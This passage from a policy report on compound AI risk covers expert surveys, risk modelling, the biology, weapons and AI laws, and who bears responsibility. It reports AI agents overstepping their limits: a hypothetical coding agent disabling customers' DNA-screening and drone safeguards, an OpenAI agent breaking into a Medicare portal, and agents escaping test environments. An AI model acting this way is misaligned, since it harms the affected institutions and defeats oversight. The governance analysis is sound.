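### A survey of 272 experts

Where there are no records of failures, assessors often ask experts. In a Delphi study, the experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, put 24 AI risks to 272 experts from 37 countries, in three rounds from September to November 2025. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible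 to catastrophic. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming practical, cost-effective precautions. These five risks had the highest average severity without new precautions:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% |
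| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The scores are so close that the order means little. With precautions, the chance of catastrophe fell to 12% both for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks.

Saeri and colleagues define a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. A cyberattack about ten times as costly as NotPetya would meet the financial threshold. They warn that their panelists were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a track record, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Forecasting tournaments have produced probability estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for an event with 800 million deaths.

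The experts did not estimate how the risks interact. One panellist wrote that national security "faces compound vulnerability", but no question measured this. The weapons and cyberattacks category also combines malware, biological weapons and autonomous weapons, so the answers can't show how any one of them affects another.

Saeri and colleagues say that they did not assess the joint probability of catastrophes and that the outcomes are probably correlated. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If each of those 18 had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% if they were independent and 10% if they always occurred together. The survey can't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

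### Estimates without a single probability

Before putting a number on a compound risk, an assessor can learn a good deal about it through pathway modelling, which means drawing the steps from a hazard to an event and then to a harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* does this for six risks, including cyberattacks, conflict between states, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For these weapons, the hazard is a model with relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the harm is mass injury and death. The paper's charts contain no probabilities. They mainly show where somebody could interrupt the sequence.

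Separate charts are poorly suited to compound risks because they leave out the links between one risk and another. The same work classifies the weapons risk as linear, with a single actor and a direct route to harm. That classification omits cases where a fault in an agent switches off a safeguard elsewhere. One remedy is to compare the charts and look for anything that appears in more than one. If the same coding agent maintains the screening software in one chart and the drone's controls in another, that agent is a possible common cause of failures in both.

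Scenario exercises find links that nobody had thought of. A group works through an invented event hour by hour, sometimes with members playing the attacker. An exercise before WannaCry might have revealed that hospitals would lose the email they needed to coordinate their response. But an exercise, however vivid, provides no evidence of how often such an event will happen. The National Research Council supports using these exercises to bring imagination into risk assessment, but wants a systematic way to add the resulting ideas to the models. It also warns that long lists of speculative attacks can disrupt planning more than they help it.

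Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes keeping numbers but giving up the single probability of disaster. Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence supports rolling a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls belief, because one of the six sides is known to have a star. The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because only two sides are known not to have one. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star, but that number doesn't show that half of the die is unknown.

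Expert estimates of AI risk can hide how much evidence is behind them. In one study that Lohn cites, a worried group and a sceptical group gave estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe that differed by a factor of 250. A stated probability of 25% might come from an expert with strong evidence on both sides, or from one who knows almost nothing and has slightly more evidence against disaster than for it. Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking for the probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

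For the maintenance accident, the evidence would be weak on both sides. Agents sometimes disable safeguards in laboratory tests, which is some evidence for it. There is no known case at two such firms, but this is only slight evidence against it because neither firm would necessarily notice. Most of the uncertainty comes from a lack of information, and an assessor can reduce some of it by asking firms which safeguards their agents can change.

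Lohn admits that the method still puts numbers on things nobody knows, and that the rules for combining experts' beliefs can give very different answers. For example, if two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe and know nothing about the remaining 85% and 80%, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If they instead assign the remainder to no catastrophe, the combined belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule. The method is therefore more useful for showing why experts disagree than for deciding who is right.

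### Common errors

Risk categories can overlap. In the Delphi study, an AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon fits both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so adding their estimates of 21.5% and 21.0% counts some disasters twice. Evidence can overlap too, so Lohn uses a different rule to combine estimates from experts who have read the same articles.

Invented multipliers are harder to spot because they look like results. An assessor who believes that AI raises threat, vulnerability and consequence might double all three and report an eightfold increase in risk, even though that figure comes from applying the same guess three times. Effects also tend to shrink from one step to the next, as the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters expected for uplift in laboratory skill.

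A conditional question that somebody could answer would be better than the multiplier. For example, if a coding agent has disabled a safeguard at one customer, at what share of the other customers has it done the same? The firm that sells the agent could answer this by counting the cases in its logs.

Long chains of events are misleading because adding detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. If a story has ten steps, each 80% likely once the previous one has happened, the chance of them all happening is only 11%. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives each of six steps towards an AI catastrophe by 2070 a probability between 65% and 95%, for a combined probability of 30%. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* compares claims with many unlikely parts to drawing a ball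 from an urn with seventeen colours. You can study the urn for months and still be about 95% confident that the next ball won't be magenta.

Multiplying the steps' probabilities can also underestimate the risk. A chain covers only one route to catastrophe, and the same reviewer put the chance of an AI catastrophe by any route at 35–40%. The steps may also share a cause. If one fault in a widely used agent makes five of the ten steps almost certain, the chance of the whole story rises from 11% to about 33%.

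## Which rules apply in each domain and what falls between them

An estimate of combined risk helps a regulator only if a rule allows the regulator to act on it. Each rule has a trigger, an enforcer and a limit on what it covers. The rules for biology and weapons mostly predate today's AI models and cover products, such as a virus or a drone, while newer AI laws cover the models. In the maintenance accident, an AI agent damaged the safeguards around two products, so both kinds of rules could apply.

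### Biology

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and has nearly 190 member states. It bans the development, production and possession of biological agents and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Because the ban depends on purpose rather than a list of agents, it already covers organisms that someone might design with AI in the future. Each member state must put the ban into its own law, which its police and courts enforce against individuals.

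Nobody checks whether states themselves comply with the biological weapons treaty. Its support office in Geneva has a handful of staff and no right to inspect, whereas the chemical weapons treaty has an organisation in The Hague that sends inspectors to factories. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the biological treaty, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. A state that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council. Russia did so in 2022 about laboratories in Ukraine, but too few members voted for an investigation.

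Synthesis screening works much closer to the point of potential misuse. In the United States, a 2024 federal framework requires scientists who spend federal grants on synthetic DNA to buy from suppliers that screen orders. The funding agency can enforce this by withholding money, but the rule doesn't cover customers who pay privately. A May 2025 executive order told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline.

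Britain published voluntary guidance for suppliers in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding duties as part of a Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and national governments must approve before it becomes law. Many large suppliers already screen orders voluntarily, under a protocol that their industry group maintains.

Under the American framework, suppliers declare their own compliance. If a software update disabled a supplier's screening after it had made a truthful declaration, the supplier could go on displaying that declaration until somebody noticed the problem.

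### Autonomous weapons

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to every weapon. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, take precautions, and call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. States that joined a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review whether each new weapon would be lawful. They don't have to publish these reviews, so outsiders rarely learn what was examined. States enforce the law mainly on their own forces, and international courts handle a few of the worst cases. Most of the law applies only in armed conflict, so if a drone kills someone at a test range in peacetime, national law applies instead.

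No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the review conference in Geneva that November did not agree on a mandate for a treaty. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

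The proposal grew weaker through the last night. It began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the later drafts, which changed the protocol to "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m., the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone. The head of Russia's delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised any negotiations.

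A group of government experts now has 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument, and states will then decide whether it will be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, regretted the outcome. The ICRC (2026) had published a working paper in August on what a binding agreement should contain. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and for limits on the rest.

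The most detailed American rule is an internal policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces receive it. The same applies to existing weapons modified to become autonomous. The main exemptions are for weapons that leave the choice of target to an operator and for supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks. The directive requires new tests when a weapon's software changes. It doesn't apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" or to systems that aren't weapons, so it covers neither an agent that breaks into networks nor one that maintains software.

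The Pentagon enforces its own policy on autonomous weapons. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, points out that senior officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining them.

NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask what would protect American and allied forces if the new version sped up deployment, shortened testing or reduced human judgement. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need updating but not replacing. The 90 days ended in early September, so it is worth checking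 whether the 2023 text still applies before relying on it.

Pentagon rules on AI-written software come from a different office than approvals for autonomous weapons. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the chief information officer signed new guidance, which took effect on 8 September. The officials who approve autonomous weapons are responsible for policy, research, purchasing and military advice. A coding agent that changes a drone's software could therefore concern two sets of officials, one interested in how the code was written and the other in what the drone does.

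### AI models and coding agents

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on the most capable ones. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce their systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. The Act doesn't cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a drone's targeting software can fall outside it even if a civilian model helped write the code.

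A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, the code names four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control over a model
- harmful manipulation

The list does not include autonomous weapons. But under the code, developers deciding which other risks to assess should consider, among other characteristics, whether a risk is "compounding or cascading". This is the closest any of these rules comes to naming compound risk. But developers have to look for such risks in their own model, and they know little about the DNA suppliers or drone contractors that use it.

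California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. Companies largely decide what the framework contains, but the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework.

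New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first set the threshold for serious harm at 100 people dead or badly injured, and later amendments brought the law close to California's. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

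| Law | How it defines the gravest harm | When developers must report an incident |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Significant effects on the EU market, or on health, safety, rights or society, that can spread at scale; no number | Without undue delay; the code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
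| New York RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours |

In California, the harm must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological or other unconventional weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Unsupervised conduct that would be murder or assault if a person did it also counts. A criminal's autonomous drone could therefore count if a covered model chose the victims. The same drone used by the US Army probably wouldn't, because the law excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

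The words "single incident" leave it unclear whether harms in different domains count together. Suppose that one fault in an agent causes a laboratory accident that badly injures 30 people and, a month later, a drone strike that injures 30 others. Together the two events pass the threshold of 50, but neither does alone. One lawyer could argue that the shared fault makes them a single incident, and another that they are separate because different machines injured people in different places, a month apart. Until a court decides, a developer can reasonably read the law either way.

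These laws apply to the model's developer, which may not be the firm that sells the agent. In the EU, the seller may have duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The Act was written with intruders in mind, and it's unclear whether an agent that switches off a customer's safeguard during an authorised job has caused a security incident. This Act, too, excludes products made only for defence.

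### The developers' own frameworks

SB 53 requires companies to follow the safety frameworks they write. A typical framework lists dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each and commits the company to stronger safeguards if a model crosses it. In biology, the threshold usually concerns uplift, such as whether the model would help a novice create a known threat. The table compares four versions from 2025.

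| Framework | Biology | Cyberattacks | Automating AI research | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, February | Threshold | Threshold | None | None |
| OpenAI, April | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | None |
| Anthropic, May | Threshold | Monitored without a formal threshold | Threshold | None |
| Google DeepMind, September | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | None |

Companies can revise these documents. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

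None of the four has a threshold for a combination of capabilities. A model that falls just short on biology and just short on cyberattacks triggers neither set of safeguards, even if one user could benefit from both abilities. How much this matters depends on whether the abilities are more dangerous together. A model that can almost plan a biological experiment and almost break into a bank, for example, isn't dangerous just because it has both partial abilities.

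Some tests already span two domains, though they don't use the word "combination". SecureBio tested whether general models could operate protein-design software, which measured coding and biological judgement in the same task. A developer can use such a result to decide whether a model has reached its biology threshold. Tests like this can detect when coding ability has made a biological hazard worse, but not the fault in the maintenance accident, because the agent there didn't help anyone with biology.

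Capability thresholds are also poorly suited to accidents at customers' sites. A developer can test a model thoroughly before release without knowing which permissions a customer will give it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* observes that risk management is less mature downstream of developers, where both safeguards in the accident failed.

Autonomous weapons are missing from the thresholds partly because developers address them through terms of use, which may forbid customers to use a model in weapons. Such a term is a promise from the customer. It requires no test of what the model can do, but it lasts only as long as both sides agree to it.

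### A contract in place of a rule

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over the company's terms of use. Anthropic had loosened them for national-security customers but still prohibited the use of its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a court's opinion on the dispute. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* interprets the order as a sign that the department would also reconsider its earlier restraints.

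On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term, and the company refused. In early March he declared it a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its products removed within 180 days.

Both sides defended their positions on safety grounds. Anthropic said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon feared that the company might disable its software during an operation. It cited Anthropic's ability to change the model and an executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch".

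Hegseth had issued the two designations under different laws, and the courts ruled differently on them. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's motives might be noble but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

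In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its Pentagon case. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, writes that the dispute could not have taken this form in Europe. The EU's AI Act wouldn't have supplied the missing limit there either, because it doesn't cover military AI. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

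While it lasted, Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited the use of its models in autonomous weapons outright, which no public rule did. Humanitarian law allows an autonomous weapon if its use meets the ordinary tests, and Directive 3000.09 allows one if senior officials approve. But Anthropic's terms bound only its own customers, and the Pentagon could buy a model elsewhere. According to Small Wars Journal, NSPM-11 also orders officials to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly departs from its policy, which gives other suppliers a reason not to insist on similar terms.

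A good argument against leaving such limits to suppliers is that voters can remove a government that makes bad decisions about weapons, but not a company's management. The Pentagon's fear also involves a common-cause failure, since a change to one model could affect every military system that depends on it. Replacing Anthropic does not by itself remove that risk, because it comes with any supplier that updates its model, including one that accepts every lawful use.

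### The maintenance accident under these rules

Suppose that both firms in the accident are American and that nobody has yet been hurt. The supplier sells to scientists with federal grants, and the contractor builds its drone for the US military. The firm that sells the coding agent rents its model from a large developer, which also sells the model in Europe.

| Rule | DNA supplier | Drone contractor | Who would hear of it | Sees both halves? |
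|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Not triggered, since nobody sought a weapon | Does not apply | Nobody | No |
| US screening framework | Supplier no longer meets it | Does not apply | Perhaps its customers, once the supplier notices | No |
| Humanitarian law | Does not apply | Mainly when someone uses the drone in a conflict | Military lawyers, if they review the change | No |
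| Directive 3000.09 | Does not apply | New tests required; senior review doubtful | Pentagon testers | No |
| State AI laws | Probably not triggered without harm | Probably not triggered without harm | Nobody yet | Only if the developer connects them |
| EU AI Act | Probably not triggered without a serious incident | Drone excluded; the model is still covered | Nobody yet | Only if the developer connects them |
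| Contract with the agent's seller | Customer may report a bug | Customer may report a bug | The seller | Yes, if both report it |

The "doubtful" for Directive 3000.09 comes from the word "intended". The directive exempts a weapon from senior review if it has no mode in which it is "intended" to work autonomously. The contractor never intended its drone to choose targets, so on a literal reading the exemption still applies. The requirement to test software changes is the better protection, because a test of the whole attack sequence would show that the approval step was missing. But that requirement works only if someone tells the testers that routine maintenance has changed the weapon's software.

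The AI laws mostly cover harm or conduct directed at the developer. Under SB 53, for example, a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can trigger a report even if nobody gets hurt, if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In the accident, the agent removed its customers' safeguards but left the developer's monitoring alone. California would probably receive no report until someone had died or been injured, and perhaps not even then, because the law requires a loss of control over the model and the agent was doing a job its customer had given it.

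Only the seller of the agent is likely to see both halves of the problem, and it would have limited information. The supplier would report that held orders had gone through, and the contractor would report that a confirmation screen had disappeared. Two support engineers might handle these reports separately, and neither report would mention a weapon or a virus. The seller has a commercial reason to find the shared fault, but also a commercial reason to fix it quietly. Liability law would determine who has to pay if harm followed.

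### What separate rules catch and miss

The Federation of American Scientists writes that AI risk "does not sit within any single domain or threat actor". Several existing rules suggest that siloed governance, with separate laws and agencies for each hazard, can still cover some compound risks.

The best counterexample is UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004), which binds every state. It requires governments to outlaw the acquisition and use of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state actors such as terrorist groups, and to control the materials involved. It also covers means of delivery, which it defines to include unmanned systems specially designed for such weapons. A terrorist's plan to build a drone for a biological weapon therefore falls under a single rule, whether or not a coding agent wrote the drone's software. The Biological Weapons Convention, which applies to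 states, also bans delivery equipment along with the biological agents themselves.

Resolution 1540 doesn't cover an ordinary drone that someone later misuses, because its definition of delivery systems includes only those "specially designed" to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A Security Council committee collects national reports and helps states comply, but it can't inspect or punish anyone. The resolution also depends on each government to pass good laws and enforce them, and some have done much less than others.

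Rules that apply to the model itself also span domains. SB 53 covers unsupervised cyberattacks and help with biological weapons in one definition, the EU code puts both on one list, and most developers' frameworks have thresholds for both. A regulator who receives reports on both subjects has a chance of noticing a pattern. Emergency planners have prepared for several hazards at once for decades, because influenza patients and burn patients both need hospital beds.

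Existing rules therefore deal best with combinations that somebody intends. A law can ban an attacker's purpose whatever tools the attacker uses. When accidents share a cause, there is no purpose to ban, and separate offices see the effects as unrelated faults. The claim about silos is mostly right for these accidents.

Even so, many of the gaps in the accident do not come from silos, and merging the agencies would not close them. The biological treaty has no inspectors, the American screening rule covers only some customers, and a single state can block an agreement on autonomous weapons. Each half of the accident could also be fixed within its own domain. The supplier could send a dummy order through its screening after every update, and the contractor could repeat the attack-approval test. Each would then find and repair its own fault without knowing about the other.

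They could not repair the agent itself. Several thousand other customers use it, and some of them have safeguards that no law mentions. Each domain's regulator could do its job perfectly and still not know that the lapse it has just closed is one of many. The regulators therefore lack information about a shared fault, which is a narrower problem than "AI governance is siloed" suggests. That information matters most between the first repair and the last.

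### The case for specialised bodies

There are good reasons to oversee these domains separately, most obviously that each requires different expertise. A specialist in weapons law, for example, can't judge whether an unfamiliar DNA sequence is dangerous. A single agency for all AI hazards would need to hire biologists, military engineers and software specialists, and would probably put them in separate departments, so the same divisions would remain within the agency.

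Specialised bodies can also achieve a great deal when they have real powers. By 2023, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile its member states had declared. They had a single subject and worked under a treaty that specified what to look for and gave them the right to enter the sites.

International agreement is harder to reach on broader subjects. After more than ten years of talks on autonomous weapons alone, states could not agree on the word "negotiate". A treaty that also covered biological design and coding agents would involve more ministries and industries with interests to protect, and would give any state that wanted to delay more wording to dispute.

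Clear duties are another advantage. If one office is responsible for synthesis screening, everybody knows whom to contact and hold accountable. If three offices share the task, each may assume that another has done it, and in an emergency nobody may be sure who should lead, as happened at first during the WannaCry ransomware attack. Merging agencies doesn't reliably solve this problem. In 2003, the United States put 22 of them into its Department of Homeland Security, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency. When the response to Hurricane Katrina failed two years later, critics partly blamed the merger, which they thought had made terrorism a higher priority than floods.

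Secrecy may be the strongest argument for keeping biosecurity and weapons files separate. An attacker who learned that a supplier's screening was down would know when to place an order, and details of a drone's software could help an enemy defeat it. Every additional office that receives such information could leak it, so biosecurity officials and weapons engineers have good reason not to read each other's files. But they could discover that they had the same problem without sharing those files. The official could withhold the order and the engineer could withhold the design, while both still named the maintenance agent that made the change.

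## Who is responsible when a harm crosses domains

So far, the maintenance accident has harmed nobody. Suppose the DNA supplier now ships an order that a reviewer would have stopped, and the customer uses it to make 40 people ill. Suppose the contractor's drone, on a test flight near the factory, then attacks a car that its operator never approved as a target and injures two people.

To find out who is responsible for a harm that crosses domains, an assessor can start from the harm and work backwards through the operator who was using the product, the organisation that deployed the agent, the firm that supplied it, the developer of the underlying model, and finally the state. At each step the assessor asks who could foresee the harm, who could prevent it, who had a legal duty to prevent it, and what records exist. The answers often point to different parties. For example, the developer may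 know best how the model misbehaves, while only the deploying organisation knows that the agent has access to a safeguard.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

| Kind | What someone has to show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | A person had a choice, and knew or should have known better | Blame, apology, resignation |
| Civil | A breach of duty or a defective product probably caused a loss | Compensation |
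| Criminal | A forbidden act, usually with a guilty state of mind, beyond reasonable doubt | A fine or prison |
| State | Conduct that counts as the state's own broke an international obligation | An end to the breach, and reparation |

Moral blame, civil liability, criminal guilt and state responsibility are separate, so the lack of a criminal conviction after an accident doesn't settle the other three. An engineer who ignores a colleague's worry may deserve blame without having broken any law. A manufacturer may owe compensation for a defect that it took reasonable care to avoid, and a state may break international law even if none of its officials committed a crime.

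### Many hands and the responsibility gap

In a 1980 article on public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for them. He preferred to ask what each person did and knew. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores what that person could have known, and blaming everyone, because that lets each individual off lightly.

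Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, at least three of whom died. The software contained errors, the manufacturer had removed the mechanical safety locks of earlier models, and hospital staff had grown used to meaningless error messages. Nissenbaum argues that accountability also suffers because people accept bugs as a fact of life and blame the computer, and because software companies insist on owning their products while disclaiming liability for them.

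A responsibility gap occurs when nobody seems to deserve blame for a harm, whereas in a case of many hands several people each have a small share. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the maker of a machine that keeps learning can't predict what it will do, and so lacks the control needed to be blamed fairly. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies this to autonomous weapons. Sparrow concludes that it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander and pointless to punish the machine, so he thinks it is wrong to use such weapons.

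The usual reply is that people who deploy a system are responsible for that decision, including the decision to use something they can't predict. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose beside a playground can't know which child it will bite, but is still to blame. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) compare weapons with bridges. Whoever decides how often a bridge may fail is responsible for that standard, and the builders are responsible for meeting it. If a bridge meets a reasonable standard and still collapses in a freak flood, there may be nobody to blame, as with other bad luck.

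Holding the person who deployed the system responsible works well for a commander, who knows that sending out an autonomous weapon is a grave decision. It works less well for the manager at the DNA supplier, who bought the agent as a maintenance tool and may never have thought of this as a decision about safety. The seller knew more about what the agent might do, and so deserves more of the blame. When no one seems responsible, an assessor can often identify who is by asking who had the relevant information and withheld it.

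Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and that software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for this position, in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

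Blame is even harder to assign when several agents work together. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call this accountability diffusion and compare it with the bystander effect in people. In the best-known experiment, from 1968, 85% of participants who thought that only they could hear a stranger having a seizure went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought that four others could hear it too. With AI, a user can divide a harmful job into steps that look innocent and give each one to a different company's model. None of the developers' records would then show anything wrong. Hammond and colleagues want methods for dividing credit and blame among systems that act jointly. Under any such method, a person or an organisation would still have to pay for the harm, because an agent has no money.

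### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, OpenAI was running an agent internally, without the safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament. The agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or login details.

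OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after looking back through billions of agent runs. OpenAI may have been unaware of it for up to 54 days before that. It told no one in Australia until 10 September, about 83 days after the break-in, when it emailed an inbox where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, collects security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email, about 92 days after the break-in.

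Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations in late September and complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). Three other government systems may have been affected. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, published by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), calls both the timing and the method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, but the company's later cooperation constructive. It also faults the government's procedures, which suited malicious attacks and did not help officials recognise something new.

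This case is one of the simplest examples of the problem of many hands. OpenAI had developed the model, built the agent and set it to work, so it had no supplier or customer to blame. It could have prevented the breach by limiting what the agent could reach. Services Australia could also have prevented it by securing its portal, which let a visitor without an account make the server carry out instructions. OpenAI alone held most of the records, and finding the relevant ones took weeks.

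Whether OpenAI should have foreseen the harm is harder to judge. PM&C says that developers can see their models' behaviour and emerging risks better than anyone else. The Australian law firm Sparke Helmore's note *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* lists similar incidents that became public in July. An OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had got into three organisations' systems during tests where there was a misunderstanding about whether it had internet access. These announcements came after the Medicare breach, so they don't prove that OpenAI should have expected it. But if a developer's agent causes a similar breach next year, the developer will find it difficult to claim that it was unexpected.

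No criminal charge had followed by mid-November. Laws against hacking generally require a person to intend the access and know it is unauthorised, but OpenAI's staff had asked for research. Several Australian AI experts wanted a prosecution anyway. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese gave no direct answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. Civil law offered little recourse either, because compensation depends on loss and Albanese called the direct effects minor.

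The government instead accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider a new criminal offence of "failure to prevent". A company would commit the offence if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* describes the offence as a world first.

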